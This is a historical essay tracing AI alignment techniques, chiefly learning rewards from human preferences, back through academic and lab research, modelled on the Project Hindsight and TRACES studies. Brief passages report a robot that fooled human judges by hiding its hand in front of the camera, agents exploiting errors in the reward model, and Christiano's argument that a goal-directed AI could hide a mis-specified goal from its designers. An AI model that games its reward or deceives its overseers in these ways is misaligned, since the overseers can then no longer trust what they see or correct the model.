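# Where Today's AI Alignment Techniques Came From: Tracing the Academic, Lab and Independent Research Behind Them

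## How Hindsight and TRACES traced technologies back to research

AI alignment research develops techniques for making AI systems do what people intend, or for checking whether they do. One such technique trains a chatbot to give the answers that human judges prefer. Another searches the numbers a neural network computes internally for clues to what the network represents. Developers already use some of these techniques in their products and are still experimenting with others. Each technique began with somebody who had an idea, tested it and passed it on.

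The research that could have produced these techniques falls into three sectors, based on who did it. Academic work is by people employed or studying at a university or public research institute at the time. Lab work is by people employed at companies that develop AI models, known in the field as "labs", such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Independent work comes from outside both, from non-profits, small research groups, people living on grants, unpaid researchers and writers on internet forums.

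Where alignment techniques came from matters for funding. A foundation that wants safer AI has to decide whether its next grant would do more good at a university or a small non-profit, or whether companies would do the work anyway. Universities that ask for public money need examples of campus ideas that ended up in use. Companies have a stake too, because some of them argue that good safety research needs access to the most capable models, which is also an argument for building those models. Since all these groups have an interest in the result, it seems wise to set the counting rules before looking at the cases.

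Two US agencies had a very similar argument in the 1960s. The Department of Defense wanted to know what its research spending had contributed to its weapons. The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, wanted to know what such research had contributed to civilian technology. Each sponsored a study that traced finished technologies back, person by person and paper by paper, to the research behind them. The studies reached nearly opposite conclusions, and most of the reasons they differed also apply to alignment.

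### Project Hindsight

The Pentagon's study was *Project Hindsight* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Harold Brown, who then ran that office, ordered it in a July 1965 memorandum. Colonel Raymond Isenson of the US Army directed the work and took responsibility for the final report. Brown wanted to know which management conditions made research results likely to be used, and to measure how much of the improvement from one generation of weapons to the next came from the Defense Department's investment in research. For the measurement, economists at the Institute for Defense Analyses and the RAND Corporation tried without success to construct an index of value against cost, and the department eventually dropped the attempt. The remaining work was a very large effort to trace technologies back to research.

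Hindsight began with twenty weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, an antisubmarine torpedo, two sea mines, a howitzer, a night-vision scope, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Isenson chose them to balance the types of equipment and, where possible, to include systems with a comparable predecessor, so that investigators could compare the two and see what to look for. The new howitzer, for instance, was light enough for a helicopter to carry and fired about 40 percent further than the old one. The investigators attributed that improvement to between five and seven advances, among them a better steel and a way of welding aluminium. Getting from the first Minuteman missile to the second took about fifty advances.

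Most of the investigators were the department's own scientists and engineers, and each team had about three months per system. A team went through the documentation component by component, then asked the main contractor's engineers where the design used science or technology that its predecessor lacked. For each clue, the team asked the current user of the technique where it had come from, went to that person or document, and kept tracing sources until it reached whoever had the idea. Isenson preferred government staff for this because he expected companies to guard their secrets less closely with a government agency than with an outside contractor.

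The teams counted "research or exploratory development events". The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defined such an event as the occurrence of a novel idea and the work of examining or testing it. An event ended when researchers first showed that the idea worked, so it did not include building a prototype or a product. Isenson deliberately kept events short so that each would have one manager, one budget and a handful of people whom the team could name. The median technology event that the department funded cost about $45,000, and the median science event about $60,000.

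The final report describes one event in full as a model. In October 1957, William Guier and George Weiffenbach of the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University began working out how to determine a satellite's orbit from its radio signal. Cameras could already track satellites, but only in clear, dark skies, and the existing radio method gave only a line of position. The two researchers used the Doppler shift, the apparent change in a signal's frequency as its source approaches and then recedes. After about six months, they could use a single pass overhead to calculate all six numbers that describe an orbit. The event ends with their write-up in April 1958. The navigation satellite that the US Navy launched in 1963 depended on this event and many others.

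The team traced a technology back to the predecessor's development if the predecessor had contained a cruder version of it, and to about 1945 if it had not. For science, Isenson accepted a few events from as early as 1935, so the common description of Hindsight as a count of post-war work is right for technology but slightly too strict for science. Because the limit was a date and not a number of years, later systems got longer windows. The Hound Dog missile, essentially complete in 1959, got about fourteen years, and the night-vision scope, which reached the field in 1965, got about twenty.

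The teams documented 710 events in all, which Isenson estimated was between a third and a half of what an exhaustive search would have found. They documented about 20 percent of the likely events for the C-141 transport aircraft and over 95 percent for the sea mines.

### What Hindsight found

The most famous result is that 91 percent of the events were technology and 9 percent were science. The definition of science was strict. It included mathematics, theory about natural phenomena, experiments to test a theory and the exploration of new phenomena, but not developing a new material or trying out a new principle in a device. Job titles made no difference, so a university physicist whose work leaned towards technology produced a technology event. The department's "research" budget was about a third the size of its exploratory development budget, yet science made up less than a tenth of the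 events. Isenson suggested that a good part of what the department, his own employer, funded as research was really technology.

The teams also recorded why people had started the work. In 61 percent of the events, the aim was to meet the needs of a specific system, which was either a concept or in advanced development (41 percent) or already in engineering development (20 percent). Another 27 percent aimed at general military technology, such as better rocket propellants. Undirected research, done for the sake of understanding and outside any larger programme, accounted for about 0.2 percent, or one or two of the 710 events.

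The department had directly funded 85 percent of the events, and defence companies had funded another 9 percent, largely out of income from earlier defence contracts. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering compared this 94 percent with total spending on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, when the department spent about $10 billion and industry and other government agencies spent about $6 billion. If useful knowledge had emerged in proportion to spending, the other funders should have supplied nearly 40 percent of it, but they supplied about 6 percent. Isenson concluded that the department could not count on anybody else to do its research.

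That inference is weaker than it looks because the teams started from weapons, which were likely to contain research whose funders wanted weapons. Tracing back from a missile could not reveal what the other $6 billion achieved in medicine, farming or consumer electronics. The same problem arises whenever the organisation that builds the product being traced also funds research, as AI companies do today.

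Who did the research differed considerably from who paid for it. Government laboratories took part in 43.6 percent of cases, industrial laboratories in 44.2 percent, universities in 10.6 percent and foreign laboratories in 1.6 percent. About half of the universities' share came from large university-run research centres, a type that includes the Jet Propulsion Laboratory of the California Institute of Technology, and the other half came from ordinary academic departments. Universities did about a tenth of the work but funded at most about 1 percent of it with their own money, so any statement about their contribution has to specify whether it means research or funding.

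Universities also contributed by training researchers, which the event count left out. A count by place of work credits only the company when a university-trained researcher makes a contribution there. The 23 universities that did most of the department's academic research awarded 25 percent of American doctorates, but they had trained 50 percent of the PhD holders whom the teams identified as contributors.

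Isenson cautioned that the findings supported no conclusion about the value of the total stock of knowledge. He wrote that counting the uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law in the twenty systems would give a total far larger than the number of recent events. He also doubted that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics.

### TRACES

The quarrel started well before the final report. The department released an interim report in 1966, and Chalmers Sherwin, who had overseen the project from the Pentagon, summarised the findings with Isenson in *Science* in June 1967. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in 1966 that the National Science Foundation and the government's Office of Science and Technology had seen a draft and worried that it gave basic research so little credit. The draft had described the contribution of recent undirected research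 as very small. The published version stated instead that recent research had contributed most when it was "oriented", meaning aimed at a problem.

The foundation then paid for its own study, which the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology published in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES). Its researchers traced five civilian innovations back to earlier research: magnetic ferrites (iron-based ceramics used in electronics for their magnetic properties), the videotape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way of trapping short-lived molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them). They set no limit on how far back they would go, and they ended each history once the innovation had been introduced.

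They sorted events into three classes. Non-mission research was the search for knowledge "without special regard for its application". Mission-oriented research developed information for a specific application before anybody had built a prototype. Development and application covered prototypes and engineering design for a product. About 70 percent of the events came out as non-mission research, and most of these were old by the time the innovation arrived:

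| Years before the innovation | Share of non-mission events that had already occurred | Share of mission-oriented events that had already occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

Two fifths of all the non-mission research took place between 30 and 20 years before the innovation. Mission-oriented research picked up only about 25 years before the innovation, and more than a third of it took place in the last 10 years. This timing is consistent with understanding coming first and mission-oriented work following once there is something to apply. The TRACES researchers acknowledged that the Second World War, which brought a great deal of mission-oriented research, may also partly explain the timing.

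### Why the two studies disagreed

The right comparison for the 70 percent in TRACES is Hindsight's 0.2 percent for undirected research, since both figures are based on the motive for the work. People usually compare the 70 percent with Hindsight's 9 percent, which is the share of events classed as science rather than technology. The two studies therefore disagree much more than the usual comparison suggests.

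The twenty-year window explains part of the difference between the two studies, and the TRACES timings allow a rough estimate of how much. If 70 of 100 events are non-mission, a twenty-year limit removes 49 of them and leaves 21. Of the other 30, it removes about 11 if all were mission-oriented, and perhaps none if most were late development work. The non-mission share therefore drops from 70 percent to somewhere between 41 and 53 percent, which is still around two hundred times the figure in Hindsight.

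In Hindsight, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found a median of nine years between a piece of directed basic research and its use in a weapon, and put the delay for undirected research at twenty years or more. A study that looks back only about twenty years will miss most research that takes longer than that to be used. Isenson accepted this, and wrote that nobody could draw valid conclusions from Hindsight about the long-term value of undirected research.

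The two studies also chose different endpoints. Hindsight started from upgrades, where a missile or a torpedo already existed and engineers made a better one. The TRACES researchers started from things that had been new to the world, and they stopped at the moment of introduction, just before the long run of improvements. Because the studies covered different stages of different technologies, they could both be right. The first electron microscope probably owed more to basic physics than the second version of a torpedo did.

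The categories matter at least as much, as the transistor shows. Hindsight's teams identified eight events in its history. Isenson classed all eight as directed research because they took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which he considered obviously oriented towards applications. Someone else could judge the same solid-state physics by what the physicists themselves were trying to do, and class several of the eight as undirected. In TRACES, the latitude in classification favored non-mission research. Each innovation had its own team, which classified events independently and with less detailed guidance than Hindsight's scheme provided. Under a strict reading of "for a specific application", work on a new material or device principle could count as non-mission research, whereas Hindsight's rules classed both as technology.

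Finally, each study reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor. The Department of Defense wanted efficient weapons research and had a budget to defend. The National Science Foundation existed to fund research without a mission, and Hindsight had cast doubt on the case for such funding. This does not mean that anybody cheated. Each choice can be defended on its own, but the choices within each study tended to favour the sponsor. The pattern continued after the 1960s. *Critical Technology Events (CTEs) that Support the Rationale for Army Laboratories*, by Ratches and Lyons, later used Hindsight as a model for tracing the origins of Army weapons, and its purpose, as the title indicates, was to support the case for the Army's laboratories.

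### Critics and defenders

Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the National Science Foundation, published a scathing critique of Hindsight in 1971. His main complaint was that the method gives every event the same weight. An event in the history of the transistor, which made new kinds of weapons possible, counts the same as a better way to weld a bracket. He also thought that historians and management scholars should have played a larger part in the work.

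Isenson defended giving the advances equal weight on the grounds that a system needs every one of its parts. A transistor would have been no use in a missile's guidance computer, he argued, if the capacitors had still been large and leaky and the power had come from lead storage batteries. This shows that each advance was necessary, but it doesn't show how hard each was to achieve, or how soon somebody else would have made it. Isenson limited the claim to advances within a single weapon system, and granted that an advance with many uses must be worth more than an advance with one. He believed that over 80 percent of the events had found at least three further uses outside the twenty systems.

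The economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg discussed Hindsight in a 1979 review of studies that credited innovation to demand. They agreed with critics that earlier science, done without any military purpose, had mattered much more than Hindsight's limited time window showed. They also distrusted how these studies used the idea of "need". Almost any successful invention meets some need, so finding a need behind each success does not establish that the need produced it. This matters for the 61 percent figure because the teams often asked people about work they had done ten or twenty years earlier. By then the work had become part of a missile, and it would be natural to remember it as having been meant for missiles from the start. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded that researchers often had difficulty tracing their own motives, but thought that only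 2 or 3 percent of the events might belong in a neighbouring category as a result.

In 2019, defenders of Hindsight, one of them a civil servant at NASA, argued that twenty years looks like a sensible outer limit for a mature technology. For each weapon, the number of events falls as one goes back beyond about five years before the system's development. If the twenty-year window had cut off a large body of earlier research, they reasoned, events should have become more frequent towards its edge. They also predicted that somebody who repeated the study fifty years later, on the weapons of 2014, would again find little basic science within twenty years, and that a critic would again have to ask for a longer window to find any.

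This is a good argument about technology events, which make up 91 percent of the data and so determine the shape of the curve, but it settles much less about science. According to TRACES, most non-mission research happens more than twenty years before the innovation, so its peak would lie outside the window that Hindsight's curve covers. The thinning could also have other causes. The teams had to stop early whenever the predecessor already used the technology, and old files and memories are harder to find. The defenders answered the worry about memory by saying that Hindsight's teams had used archives and interviewed many of the people involved. That helps, but it does not remove the effect of the stopping rule.

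Hindsight was more reliable than one might expect. Two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately. One investigated almost 40 percent more events than the other, and its list included about 90 percent of the other team's events. Their breakdowns by funder, performer and cost were essentially the same. These breakdowns also barely changed as Hindsight's collection grew from 100 events to 710. So different people who apply the same rules get much the same percentages. Hindsight and TRACES disagreed because they used different rules, and more data would not have resolved that.

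Both studies also started from successes, so neither can show how often research of a given kind leads nowhere. Failure can also be hard to judge, as in Isenson's example of the Navaho missile, which never entered service but whose development produced a great deal of technology that other weapons later used.

### Rules for tracing alignment techniques

The alignment cases follow Hindsight's basic procedure. Each case starts from a technique in its present form, called the endpoint, and works backwards through the research events that led to it. An event is one piece of research in which somebody stated a new idea and first tested it. Routine engineering does not count as an event, but deciding what is routine is a matter of judgement, as it was for Isenson, who rejected 2 or 3 percent of the events his teams had already accepted.

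The window is the number of years a trace may go back from the endpoint. The cases have no fixed window, and each trace goes back as far as the evidence supports. Each event has a date, so a reader who prefers Hindsight's limit can apply it and recount. For a technique in use in 2026, a twenty-year window would start in 2006. It would include nearly all the research on today's large neural networks but exclude the older statistics of paired comparison and most of the founding work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

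Every event then gets three codes:

| Code | Possible values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Academic, lab, independent or mixed | Where the authors worked or studied when they did the research |
| Motive | Alignment, capability or other science | Whether the authors wanted AI systems to behave as intended, to be able to do more, or neither |
| Link to the next event | Cited, attested by participants, shared people, or resemblance only | The evidence that one event led to the next |

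Sector and motive are coded separately because of the transistor. Isenson inferred motive from the employer, so his figures cannot show whether a commercial laboratory did curiosity-driven work. The distinction matters in AI because company researchers sometimes work on alignment and university researchers often work on capability. When a piece of work has authors from more than one sector, they share the credit equally. This is crude because it treats the person who had the idea and the person who ran the last experiment alike, but any other division would require knowing who did what, and papers seldom contain enough detail.

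Coding events by where the researcher worked at the time also means that someone who has an idea as a doctoral student and develops it at a company produces one academic event and one lab event. As in Hindsight, the education itself does not count as an event. The third kind of link, shared people, still records such moves.

Links need grades because citations alone would miss too much. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering studied how ideas passed from their originators to their users. For science events, publications accounted for 53 percent of the transfers and personal contact for 45 percent. Personal contact accounted for 64 percent in exploratory development and 79 percent in design work. AI researchers publish quickly and cite heavily, so their balance may differ, but conversations and job changes surely still matter a lot. A citation can also be a courtesy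 to work that had no influence. Testimony from participants helps with both problems but has its own bias. Hindsight's investigators noticed that companies readily supplied reports of their contributions to the Minuteman missile, while government laboratories had lost the staff and the records. A well-kept company history of an AI technique should be read with caution for the same reason. Resemblance is the weakest grade, because two groups can reach the same idea independently.

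Events count equally in these cases too, so Kreilkamp's objection fully applies. But each case has between six and twelve events, so a reader can examine each one and dispute its importance, which would be hard with 710.

The endpoints fall into seven groups. The first two cover reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward learned from people's judgements. One is the early work on learning a reward from human comparisons, and the other is its later use on language models. The third group contains methods that simplify or replace parts of RLHF, including direct preference optimization, feedback from other AI models, and rewards that a program can check. The fourth is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The fifth is sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal numbers into parts that people can interpret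 more easily. The sixth contains probes, activation patching and steering vectors, which read or change those numbers. The seventh is reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

This selection covers both halves of the definition, making systems behave and checking whether they do, and each of the seven groups has enough of a public record to trace. It also includes debate, which developers have used far less than RLHF. Leaving debate out would have repeated a weakness of Hindsight, because a list of only what companies have adopted favours research that companies wanted.

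Like Isenson's twenty systems, though, the seven groups were chosen deliberately, not at random, and a different choice would give different totals. Adding methods that protect image classifiers against doctored inputs, a large academic field, would probably raise the universities' share. The companies' share would probably rise if the groups included the filters that companies place around their chatbots, to the extent that the companies have published how the filters work. The way the research is divided also affects the totals, because treating human feedback as two groups gives it more events than it would have had as one.

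## Learning a reward from human comparisons, up to 2017

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that scores a program's behaviour. In chess or Go, a short script can supply the reward by checking who won. Nobody knows how to write such a script for cleaning a table or holding a good conversation. The first group of alignment techniques uses human judgments instead. A person watches two short examples of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. With enough of these choices, a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which behaviour people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.

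This section traces the research up to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote at OpenAI and DeepMind. They used the method to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Researchers later applied it to language models.

### How choices become a reward

Suppose the reward model scores every moment of two video clips, and the scores add up to a total of R_A for clip A and R_B for clip B. To turn the totals into a prediction, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

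$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

The chance that clip A is preferred depends only on the gap between the two totals. It is 50 percent when the totals are equal and approaches 100 percent as A's total rises further above the other clip's. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

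Training also needs a loss, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the choices people made. For one comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clip the person chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{the chosen clip})$$

The loss is near zero when the reward model confidently predicts the clip the person chose, and large when it confidently predicts the other one. If the person declares a tie, each clip counts as half a choice. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss over all the comparisons.

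For example, if clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of being picked. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two totals towards each other. If training changed the totals directly, with a step size of 0.5, A would drop to 1.63 and B would rise to 1.37, so A's predicted chance would fall from 73 to 57 percent. Had the person picked A, that chance would have risen only to 78 percent, because the prediction already favored A. In a real reward model, one choice also changes the scores of other clips that resemble these two.

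People sometimes press the wrong button. If someone did so when comparing two clips whose reward totals differ by 10, the plain formula would produce a loss of 10 and push the model towards the mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. This caps every prediction at 95 percent and the loss from any single answer at about 3.

### The academic line

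The idea of inferring a hidden scale from pairwise choices came from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone of the University of Chicago wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as how serious people think different crimes are. He assumed that each item makes an impression whose strength varies along a bell curve, and that people choose the item that makes the stronger impression at that moment. If nine people in ten put A above B, the two items must lie far apart on the scale. Bradley and Terry, at the Virginia Polytechnic Institute, got very similar predictions from a formula that was easier to calculate. They apparently did not know that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published the same formula in 1929 for ranking chess players.

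In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley, took a different approach to the problem and published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. These algorithms look for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. One difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, explains any behaviour. Another difficulty is that somebody has to demonstrate the task first, which is hard when the learner is a robot whose body works nothing like a human's.

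In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin removed the need for a demonstration with a system called TAMER. A person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval. TAMER learns to predict those signals and picks the actions it expects the person to approve of most, so it already used a learned model of human judgement in place of a reward. But it relied on ratings rather than comparisons, and the person had to watch the program live, which is practical only for tasks a program can learn quickly, not for an Atari game that takes thousands of hours of play.

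Two European groups brought preferences into reinforcement learning in 2011. In France, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had a program demonstrate several behaviours, asked an expert to rank them, and used the rankings to learn how to value a behaviour. A year later they added a way of choosing demonstrations to reduce how many the expert had to rank. In Germany, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues worked with preferences between individual actions, which they derived from a known reward without asking an expert.

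*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* is the closest ancestor of the 2017 paper. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) wrote it at Oregon State University with a grant from the US Office of Naval Research. Their method shows an expert two short clips that start from the same situation and asks which looks more like the target behaviour. They thought experts would find short clips much more manageable than the long performances that Akrour's method required. Their model of the answers is closer to Thurstone's than to Bradley and Terry's. It assumes that the expert prefers the clip closer to what the target behaviour would have produced, with some bell-curve noise in the judgement. The program keeps a sample of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) that fit the answers so far. It asks either about situations in which two candidates would behave differently,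 or about pairs of clips for which the answer should change its estimate of the target policy the most.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on four standard problems: swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, driving an underpowered car up a hill, balancing a pole on a cart, and keeping a bicycle upright. Choosing the questions well sometimes made a large difference. On the hill problem, it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 well-chosen ones, but on the handstand, 25 random questions were enough. The study's main weakness is that a program that already knew the target behaviour answered every question instead of a person, so the results couldn't show whether people would answer well enough.

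### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acted and learned to earn more of the reward predicted by a model. In the second, software sent a person pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and the person could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". In the third, the reward model trained on these answers and passed its updated scores to the agent. The researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and averaged them, and the software sent out the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most.

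The main tests used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a built-in reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen because a reward model could have learned to read it. They also stopped telling the agent when an episode had ended, because if episodes end whenever the agent falls over, it can learn from that alone that falling is bad. Contractors who did not know the algorithm made most of the comparisons. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

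On the robot tasks, training on about 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. The contractors followed a written guide rather than their own tastes. For a one-legged robot, they had to favour the clip in which it moved further to the right and break ties by height. These tests therefore show that people can pass on a goal through comparisons, which is easier than finding out what people want. The guide for a robot known as Ant even improved on the true reward. Contractors had to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their answers worked better than those of a program that compared the true rewards without error.

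Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents learned a good deal in most games but often did worse than agents that could see the true score. Human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning at Enduro, a driving game, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, which an agent rarely manages by chance. At Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because very short clips of that game are confusing. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter than the joint paper and wrote that the system failed to work at all in Q\*bert and Breakout. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the others are averages of several runs, so small differences between tasks may be noise.

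The researchers also tried behaviours for which nobody had a reward. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent also needed about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a much less elegant flip. Another robot learned to run on one leg, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic instead of overtaking it. The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how untrained people would do.

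When the researchers collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, agents found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and kept the same volley going indefinitely. OpenAI also described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the human judges into thinking it was grasping the object. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps with the Pong problem, but it could not have fixed the robot problem, because the judges themselves were wrong. OpenAI dealt with that by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

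### What the paper took from earlier work

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014, and wrote that their way of asking for feedback "closely follows" Wilson and colleagues. The choice formula came from Bradley and Terry. Asking where the reward estimate is least certain resembles a method that Christian Daniel and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, published for robots in 2014. On some tasks, however, random questions worked better. Wilson and colleagues had also given the main reason for using comparisons, that people can recognise good behaviour they could not demonstrate, in their introduction five years earlier.

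Most of the changes that Christiano and colleagues made in 2017 were needed because their tasks were bigger. Akrour and colleagues had worked on problems with at most four degrees of freedom or a small number of states, and had assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-picked features. The 2017 system replaced this sum with a neural network, which could learn a reward from the pixels of an Atari screen. Its contractors compared clips instead of the whole performances that Akrour's experts had judged, so the 2017 experiments collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. Wilson and colleagues had assumed that the program could restart from any situation, so that both clips would begin in the same place. Christiano and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that people could still compare the clips. They also used real people, whose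 answers on the robot tasks were between half as efficient and fully as efficient as error-free answers.

They claimed that the scale was new, presenting the work as the first evidence that learning from human preferences could work economically with state-of-the-art reinforcement learning, on behaviour much more complex than anybody had taught this way before. This seems accurate. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, similarly treats the paper as an extension of earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks.

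Academic and company researchers also appear to have been in personal contact. In their acknowledgements, Christiano and colleagues thank Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot for reading drafts. Pietquin and Piot had co-written one of the earlier papers on learning from human ratings that Christiano and colleagues cite.

One Atari run cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The full set of experiments took many runs, but a university group could probably have paid for a smaller version. A lack of expertise is therefore a better explanation than a lack of money for why academics had not already done it, because deep reinforcement learning was only a few years old and DeepMind had developed much of it. The researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind also had a reason to want the method to scale that was absent from the earlier academic papers.

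### The alignment argument

Before he joined OpenAI, Christiano had argued in public posts that AI systems should act on predictions of human judgement. *Approval directed agents*, a post from about 2014 hosted on the website Arbital, describes a machine, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each available action if he thought about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano argued that a capable machine built to pursue a goal has a reason to hide the problem from its designers if they get the goal slightly wrong. If Hugh rates carelessly, however, Arthur will just behave carelessly, and Hugh will notice and can correct it.

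Christiano related the argument to "indirect normativity", the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining what is good by describing how to find out. But Christiano's version was closer to something an engineer could build. He described how Arthur could learn from examples, with Hugh rating some actions and a model learning to predict how he would rate others. Christiano wrote that he would not want to use this method when the stakes were high. A follow-up post, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, started from a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm, which brought the proposal nearer to the 2017 design.

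A model that predicts human ratings and guides a machine's actions is recognisably a reward model, though TAMER already had one in 2009. In Christiano's proposal, Hugh rates single actions rather than comparing pairs of clips. Arthur also takes whichever action Hugh would rate most highly, whereas the 2017 agents try to maximise predicted reward over time, which makes the prediction a goal to pursue. Christiano had warned in the post that an agent that maximises approval might exploit errors in Hugh's ratings, and the robot's fake grasp is a good example. The posts therefore supplied a reason to replace hand-written goals with human judgement, but little of the method.

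*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, linked the earlier arguments to the experiments that followed. It listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. One was "reward hacking", where a program earns its reward in a way nobody intended. Another was how to supervise a system when people have no time to check everything it does. Dario Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI that summer. A year later he told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the preferences paper addressed these two problems. OpenAI's safety team then consisted of Amodei and Christiano.

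Amodei also said they had wanted an experiment because many of his colleagues cared about safety but doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet, and he hoped concrete results would change their minds. By his account, some were persuaded, while others replied that the paper was ordinary machine learning and that they did not see the connection to future AI. Amodei had an interest in how the work was seen, but he gave this account within weeks of the paper's release and included the unflattering reaction. DeepMind's announcement also presented the work as safety research.

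The sceptical colleagues had a point, since the method would have been useful to people with no interest in safety. Christiano and his co-authors opened their paper by arguing that removing the need for hand-written rewards would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do, and discussed misaligned goals only in the next paragraph. *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, a summary of a July 2017 discussion, records Amodei's view that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve present-day problems. Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he had mostly sped up something that would have happened anyway.

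Nearly all the parts of the method came from universities. The alignment argument mainly affected who put them together, when, and what they wanted to find out. It probably also explains why two competing companies worked on the paper together, since their safety teams had agreed to collaborate on this kind of research.

### Coding the events

Several codes in the table below are open to dispute, and the least certain is the sector of Christiano's posts. The post from about 2014 is coded as academic because the table classifies work by its author's affiliation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists Christiano at UC Berkeley in 2016, and according to the podcast AXRP (2021) he finished his doctorate in learning theory in 2017. But he wrote the posts on a public blog, outside any academic programme of research, which looks like independent work. Recoding the post as independent would give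 independent researchers their only event in this case.

That post and *Concrete Problems* also contain arguments without a test, so a strict reading of the definition of an event would exclude both. The table includes them to show where the motive came from. Christiano and colleagues did not cite the post, so a citation search would have missed it.

OpenAI counts as a lab because it developed AI models, though it was legally a non-profit in 2017. Tom Brown did his share of the work there but had moved to Google by the time of the conference version.

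In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley, also motivated by alignment, described a game in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing at first what that reward is. Christiano and colleagues noted in their preprint that their method could be seen as a case of this game, but they cut the remark from the conference version, so the influence was probably small.

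The table leaves out general tools, such as the algorithms that trained the agents. Including them would add one event for the Atari algorithm, mostly from DeepMind, and one for the robotics algorithm, from Berkeley. Each link is to the 2017 paper, except the one in the last row, which is to the later work on language models. Splitting credit for mixed work equally among its authors gives universities about 10.3 of the 12 events and labs about 1.7.

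| Year | Event | Sector | Motive | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Thurstone: a scale from pairwise judgements | Academic | Other science | Resemblance only |
| 1952 | Bradley and Terry: the choice formula | Academic | Other science | Cited |
| 2000 | Ng and Russell: inverse reinforcement learning | Academic | Capability | Cited |
| 2009 | Knox and Stone: TAMER | Academic | Capability | Cited |
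| 2011 | Akrour and colleagues: learning from an expert's rankings | Academic | Capability | Cited |
| 2011 | Fürnkranz and colleagues: preferences between actions | Academic | Capability | Cited |
| 2012 | Wilson and colleagues: questions about pairs of short clips | Academic | Capability | Cited |
| 2014 | Daniel and colleagues: asking where the reward is uncertain | Academic | Capability | Cited |
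| c. 2014 | Christiano: approval-directed agents | Academic | Alignment | Shared people |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Mixed (4 lab authors, 2 academic) | Alignment | Attested by participants |
| 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues: the game with an unknown reward | Academic | Alignment | Cited |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues: human comparisons with deep reinforcement learning | Lab | Alignment | Cited |

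## Training language models with human feedback, 2019 to 2022

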